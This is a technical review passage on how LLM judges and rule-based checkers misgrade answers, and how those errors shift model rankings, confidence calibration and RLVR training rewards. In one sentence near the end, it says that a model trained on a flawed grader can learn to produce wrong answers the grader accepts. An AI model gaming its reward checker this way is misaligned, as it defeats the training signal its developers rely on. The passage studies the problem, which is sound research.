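| Judge | NQ-open, random | NQ-open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
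| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The models failed in two ways. On NQ-open with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 27% of the answers that matched the replacement and rejected 92% of those that matched the original, so it usually accepted neither. Llama 3.3 70B more often relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. On SciQ, it accepted 58% of the answers that matched the original and only 30% of those that matched the replacement.

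Lee and colleagues also replaced some references with the judge's own wrong answers to the questions. Accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that the earlier failures happened because the references conflicted with the judge's knowledge, not simply because the references were wrong.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every test, which doesn't support their broad conclusion that the problem is fundamental and persists in larger models. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons at length before answering, also lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version. On NQ-open, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 37.3 to 40.3 points with random swaps but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 points with plausible ones.

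The basic prompt was OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt, which doesn't explicitly tell the judge to ignore its own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-4o's loss on NQ-open fell to 22.5 points with random swaps but only to 11.2 with plausible ones.

Random swaps probably exaggerate the practical problem, because a test maker is unlikely to store 126 as the number of University of California campuses. A judge that doesn't accept such a reference has at least detected something odd. Plausible swaps are more like real reference errors, and most judges handled them better.

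The judges also followed the replacement more often on questions about facts that change quickly. This helps when the reference is newer than the model, but references for these questions go out of date soonest.

### Weak judges with good references

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a good reference can matter more than a strong judge. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers.

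Five of the models then acted as judges, grading with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table gives the kappa between each of two judges and the human verdicts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Reference | Kappa, judge had been right | Kappa, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
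| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Written by a person | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own answer | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written by a person | 0.54 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o answered the finance questions better than the other five models. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference did not help it grade, because the reference contained the same mistake GPT-4o had made.

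The human raters had also seen the human-written references, which would raise their agreement with judges that saw the same text. But the benefit doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found that kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference.

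Kappa fell to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues edited the references to contain an error, but only to 0.50 when they used unrelated references from other questions. A judge that follows a wrong reference should reject nearly every correct answer, so the lower figure partly reflects judges following their instructions. In some cases a judge noticed the error, overruled the reference and graded the answer correctly.

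Published tests also contain such errors. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the references before running their experiments.

### When to obey the reference

Always grading by the reference repeats its errors, but letting the judge override it introduces the judge's own errors. Which policy is better depends on what is wrong with the reference and on the judge's knowledge.

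| Situation | Judge that obeys | Judge that uses its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is the only right answer | Grades correctly | Errs where its knowledge is wrong |
| Other answers are also right | Rejects them | Accepts those it knows to be right |
| The reference is false | Accepts the false answer and rejects the true one | Grades correctly if it knows the truth |
| The test deliberately uses a made-up fact | Grades correctly | Rejects the intended answer |

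For questions with one right answer, a simple calculation shows when overriding makes sense. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the references are wrong, that the judge is wrong about a fraction $k$ of the questions, and that the two kinds of error are independent. If the judge and the reference disagree and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the judge are

$$\frac{e(1-k)}{k(1-e)}$$

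The judge is more likely to be right than the reference only if $k$ is smaller than $e$, meaning that it makes fewer mistakes than the references do. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, and GPT-4o answered about 38% correctly. If we treat every faulty question as having a wrong reference, GPT-4o would be right in only about 2% of such disagreements. On an old set of easy questions where 20% of the references are out of date and the judge answers about 5% of the questions incorrectly, the judge would be right in about 83% of disagreements.

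Real errors are not fully independent, because the test's writers and the model may have relied on the same mistaken source. The judge then agrees with the reference, and the error may go unnoticed.

Following the reference is defensible when each question has one answer, someone has checked the references recently, and the questions are hard for the judge. It is also the only sensible policy when the reference defines the right answer, as in tests that use made-up facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with the reference reached a balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error) of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge that had background knowledge instead and 0.645 for one that had neither. Part of the advantage arose because the correct answers in that comparison repeated the reference.

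The same paper warns against relying on a reference that is only one of many acceptable outputs. When the judge checked summaries for errors, having a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods, so the evidence for this harm is weaker.

Looking beyond the reference is easier to justify when the reference list is old or incomplete and the judge has evidence to consult. The judge can still accept answers that match the reference and check only those that don't. FactForm mostly works this way, which limits the damage from the judge's own mistakes, but it also accepts most answers that repeat a false reference. Answers that matched a reference accounted for 23% of FactForm's balanced error, and most of that came from answers the annotators had judged incorrect.

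Correcting the references avoids having to choose between the two policies. Krumdick and colleagues recommend that testers at least verify the references, and found that checking model-written ones can be enough. A person could first review the answers on which graders disagree. In Feng and colleagues' sample, FactForm clearly disagreed with at least one reference-only judge on 167 of the 998 answers. A corrected reference applies to every model that takes the test, unlike a corrected verdict, which fixes only one answer.

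## What grading errors do to rankings, confidence and training

Testers often keep a grader they know to be too strict, on the grounds that it is equally strict with every model and so the comparison stays fair. A little algebra shows when that works. Let $a$ be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, $r$ the share of correct answers the grader rejects, and $w$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model's graded score is

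$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w = w + (1-r-w)\,a$$

If $r$ and $w$ are the same for two models, their graded scores differ by $1-r-w$ times the true difference. With $r$ at 20% and $w$ at 5%, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, but the better model still scores higher. If the rates differ between the models, their order can change.

### Rankings that changed with the grader

EVOUNA, the 2023 dataset of five systems' answers, contains an example of each case. Wang and colleagues scored the systems by string matching and by human judgment on Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. FiD, the oldest system, writes short answers from Wikipedia passages, while the other four, all language models, tend to answer in sentences.

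| System | NQ, people | NQ, strings | Loss | TriviaQA, people | TriviaQA, strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 14.5 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 8.0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 17.0 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 7.8 |
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 9.7 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 14.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 7.4 |

On TriviaQA, string matching gave every system a score about 8 points lower than human judgment did, and the order stayed the same. On NQ the gap ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points, and FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 swapped places. From Wang and colleagues' agreement figures, we calculate that string matching rejected about 15% of FiD's correct answers on NQ and 24% of ChatGPT-3.5's. With 3,020 questions, FiD's lead of 1.3 points under string matching could be chance. ChatGPT-3.5's lead of 4.1 points under human judgment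 is too large to be chance, so string matching at least hid a real difference.

Wang and colleagues used exact match for FiD and containment for the language models, but this difference doesn't explain the swap. Containment accepts every answer that exact match accepts, so using it for FiD could not have lowered FiD's score.

The paper also gives a second set of human scores, in which ChatGPT-3.5 ranks last on NQ. Those scores can't describe the same answers, because string matching disagreed with human raters on 15.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers. The string-matching score and the human score can therefore differ by at most 15.2 points, but the second set implies a gap of 19.6. The scores in the table are consistent with the agreement figures.

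GPT-3.5, used as a judge, ranked the systems even less accurately. It agreed with people on 93.6% of FiD's NQ answers, more often than string matching did, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's. It gave Bing Chat a score of 54.1%, the lowest of the five systems, although people had scored Bing Chat highest. Wang and colleagues suspect that Bing Chat's extra information and unusual formatting made its answers harder for GPT-3.5 to grade. Prompting GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 80.4% but lowered it on FiD's to 90.2%, so changing the prompt can also favour one system over another.

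These graders are old, but better ones have changed rankings since. In 2025 the company Hugging Face began using a new program, math-verify, to check mathematical answers on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, many models rose 200 places or more. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can move a model a long way, so the number of places overstates the change in measured ability. Xin later found that math-verify gives different verdicts under different settings.

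Some rankings change less. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of models that generate images, people corrected a judge's mistakes in an audit of five models. The leader stayed the same, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.80, which means exactly one of the ten pairs changed order, as in string matching on NQ. The swap matters to a tester choosing between those two models, but not to one who only wants to know the winner.

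Comparing the same models under different conditions is safer, because any errors a judge makes over one model's style affect both conditions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) measures how red herrings affect models' results on a graduate economics exam. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on almost all of the 2,634 responses they both graded, and the effect was the same size with either judge. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, though both judges could still make the same mistakes.

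### How a grading error favours one confidence rule

Testers also use graded answers to decide how far to trust a model's confidence. A model can output a probability that its answer is right, but this raw confidence is often too high or too low, so developers compare several *confidence rules*. One rule leaves the raw confidence unchanged. A *Platt map* adjusts it with an S-shaped curve, and an *isotonic map* turns it into steps that never go down as the raw confidence goes up. The simplest rule gives every answer the same confidence.

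A common way to choose between them is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.8, the squared gap is 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* derives what a grading error does to this comparison. Suppose that rules $a$ and $b$ give one answer the confidences $p_a$ and $p_b$, and that its label is $\ell$. The difference between their squared errors is

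$$(p_a-\ell)^2 - (p_b-\ell)^2 = p_a^2 - p_b^2 - 2\ell\,(p_a-p_b)$$

Only the last term contains the label. If the true label is $Y$ and the grader gives $s$ instead, the difference therefore changes by $-2(p_a-p_b)(s-Y)$. Let $\Delta_s$ be the difference between the two rules' Brier scores under the grader's labels and $\Delta_Y$ the difference under the true ones. Averaging over $n$ answers gives

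$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

A grading error shifts the comparison between the two rules in proportion to the gap between their confidences in the misgraded answer. If the confidences are equal, the error has no effect. Otherwise, a false rejection favours the less confident rule and a false acceptance favours the more confident one.

In one example, an isotonic map gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.72, and the raw confidence is 1.00. With the true label, the squared errors are 0.0784 and 0, so the raw confidence is better by 0.0784. Exact match marks the answer wrong, which changes the errors to 0.5184 and 1 and makes the isotonic map look better by 0.4816. This one false rejection shifts the comparison by $2 \times 0.28 \times 1 = 0.56$ towards the less confident rule.

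You can't tell from a grader's average error whether it will lead to the wrong choice, because that also depends on which answers the errors fall on. Feng and colleagues tested this with a judge that graded on a five-point scale and led to the wrong rule on one small group of answers. They kept all of its errors but shuffled them among answers with the same source, model and true label. The shuffled grades led to the same wrong choice only 8.2% of the time.

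Averaging several grades for each answer reduces a judge's random errors, but not those caused by gaps in the reference.

### What happened in the pilot and the repeat

Feng and colleagues looked for such a reversal in real data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then stated their confidence. The researchers used only exact-match labels to fit the maps on 107 questions and to choose the best rule for each model and test pair on another 48. They kept 90 questions for the final check and fixed every prediction before people labelled those answers. People judged 141 of the two models' 180 answers correct or incorrect, and nearly all the others were refusals.

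Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favoured lower confidence.

| Study | Answers | Chosen rules minus raw confidence, exact-match labels | Same difference, human labels | 95% interval, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 141 | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| Repeat | 144 | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

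In the pilot, the chosen rules looked 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence under exact match but were 0.103 points worse under human labels (0.220 compared with 0.117). By the identity, this 0.342-point change implies that the rules gave the 48 misgraded answers about 0.50 less confidence, on average, than the model did.

In practice, the chosen rules make a system withhold good answers. If it shows an answer only when the confidence is at least 0.8, it shows 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than it would with the raw confidence, and blocks only 7.8 more wrong ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't fully fix this. When Feng and colleagues set the thresholds so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, 17 wrong answers got through with the chosen rules and 11 with the raw confidence.

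The repeat used 255 new questions, and a single rule, an isotonic map, was chosen for all models and tests. The difference under human labels had the same sign but was only 0.017, and its interval included zero unless the 32 refusals were counted as failures. The pilot therefore shows that grading errors can reverse the choice, but not how often they do or how large the loss usually is.

A better grader helps in some cases. On a larger set of pilot answers, BEM, PEDANTS and three reference-based judges all selected raw confidence, the best rule according to human raters. On answers from the repeat, all five selected a worse rule, though the loss was at most 0.017. In a third check, on EVOUNA answers, only exact match and token F1 led to a clearly worse choice. Most of the other graders, including Feng and colleagues' FactForm, selected a rule 0.002 worse than the best.

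### How a verdict becomes a reward

In training, a wrong verdict changes the model itself. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program or another model can check. A widely used version, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to one question.
2. A checker compares each response with the reference and gives it a reward, usually 1 or 0.
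3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the checker rejects one of those four. Training then makes that correct response less likely. If the checker rejects all four, every reward is 0, no response is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

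*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One was "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule. Another gave two partial pressures in a full sentence that named the chemicals, where the reference listed only the numbers. The paper's own model-based checker accepted both.

Even then, the wording could affect the reward. To discourage very long output, Ma and colleagues subtracted up to half a point when an answer's length differed from the reference's. The full sentence about pressures is long enough to lose the whole half point, so training would still favour giving only the numbers.

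### Why random errors scale the signal

If a checker's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct, their average effect is easy to calculate. A correct response earns 1 with probability $1-r$ and a wrong one earns 1 with probability $w$. The difference between their expected rewards is

$$J = 1 - w - r$$

Subtracting the group average removes anything that raises all rewards equally, so the model learns which responses are better only from this difference. The difference is 1 with perfect rewards, and random errors multiply it by $J$, which equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. The same factor shrinks the gap between two models' scores when their error rates are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation in step 3 changes the scale again but not the sign.

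Gupta and Joshi, in their 2026 survey, report error rates for several checkers, from which we can calculate $J$:

| Checker | False acceptances | False rejections | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 |

On MATH-500, the language model's verdicts carry a little over half as much signal as the rules' verdicts. AceMath-7B-RM has a similar $J$ for the opposite reason, since it rejects many correct answers and accepts few wrong ones. Its error rates were measured on a different set of answers, some deliberately corrupted. Language models can do better, since $J$ would be about 0.94 at the error rates in the VisualNeedle audit, which combined exact match with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

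Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ should do over a whole training run. If $p$ is the probability that the model's response to a question is wrong, their equation for its change over time is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Wrong responses disappear if $J$ is positive and become dominant if it is negative, while nothing improves if it is zero. In this model, a smaller positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues ran experiments in which they trained a small Qwen model to write Python, with errors added to the rewards, and found that the direction changed at zero, as predicted.

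False rejections eventually slow learning more than false acceptances do. If the checker never rejects a correct response, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. If it makes any false rejections, $p$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Once nearly every response is correct, most of the zeros are false rejections, and they obscure the few that mark real mistakes.

### Where the theory and the experiments part

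Results from several experiments conflict with the prediction that noise affects only speed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with errors added to the rewards. The gap in accuracy persisted when the models wrote many more responses per question. Writing more responses uses computing power differently from training for longer, so the result doesn't directly refute the equation, but it shows that more computing power doesn't always make up for a poor checker.

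Rad and colleagues' own runs also ended at different levels. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. At a $J$ of 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Real training runs stop after a fixed time, and many include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, even the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on $J$.

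Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

The formula is least reliable when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts, those grading errors do more harm than random ones.

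Developers who know the error rates can try to correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small set of labelled answers and uses them to adjust the rewards. The method assumes that $J$ is above zero and that errors occur at random among correct answers and among wrong ones. A correct answer missing from the reference violates the second assumption, because the checker rejects it every time.

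### How many correct answers training checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well three rule-based checkers graded responses to questions from four mathematical training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after finding that these agreed with human verdicts on 1,000 examples with a kappa of 0.93. More than 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct responses, a measure called *recall*. On general science questions, recall was below 60%, and one checker accepted only 47% of correct responses.

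Recall is $1-r$, so $J$ cannot exceed recall. On those science questions, the last checker's $J$ was therefore at most 0.47, even if it accepted no wrong answers.

Recall also fell as the models that wrote the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are more difficult for rules to compare. This also affects rankings, because a rule that rejects more of the best models' correct answers will understate their lead.

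Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. A small DeepSeek model had written them for a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Two language models reviewed each response and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and judged 199 correct. They didn't report a similar check of the other responses, so the true share of correct responses could be higher.

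The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones. The DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each problem, about a million in all. If nearly all the responses the checker accepted were correct, then the checker rejected roughly 10% of the correct responses, close to the rate on MATH-500. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

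False rejections were more common when Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 difficult questions, reaching about 20% of all responses. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to about half of the questions in a batch, while the language-model reviewers rejected every response to only 35%. The model could have learned from the other 15% or so, where the reviewers accepted at least one response, but the checker gave all of those responses the same reward of 0.

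### What repairing the rejections gains

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every response the rules reject. Using it increased the resources needed for training by only 6%. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Model and checker used in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
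| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

The average rose by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. We calculate that the average gains without this set are only 0.2 and 1.6 points.

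The grading of the tests may explain part of the difference. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, while the rule-based checker graded the other three. Training with TinyV does less to teach a model the exact formats that the rules accept, so the rules may reject more of its correct answers. The true gain on those three tests could be larger than the measured gain, but confirming this would require regrading the answers with a better checker.

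Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different second checker. Their combined system raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% but took 25.7% more training time. On general science, where the rules missed more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. The scores come from the best saved version in each run.

However, a more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that was far more accurate than math-verify on stored answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.
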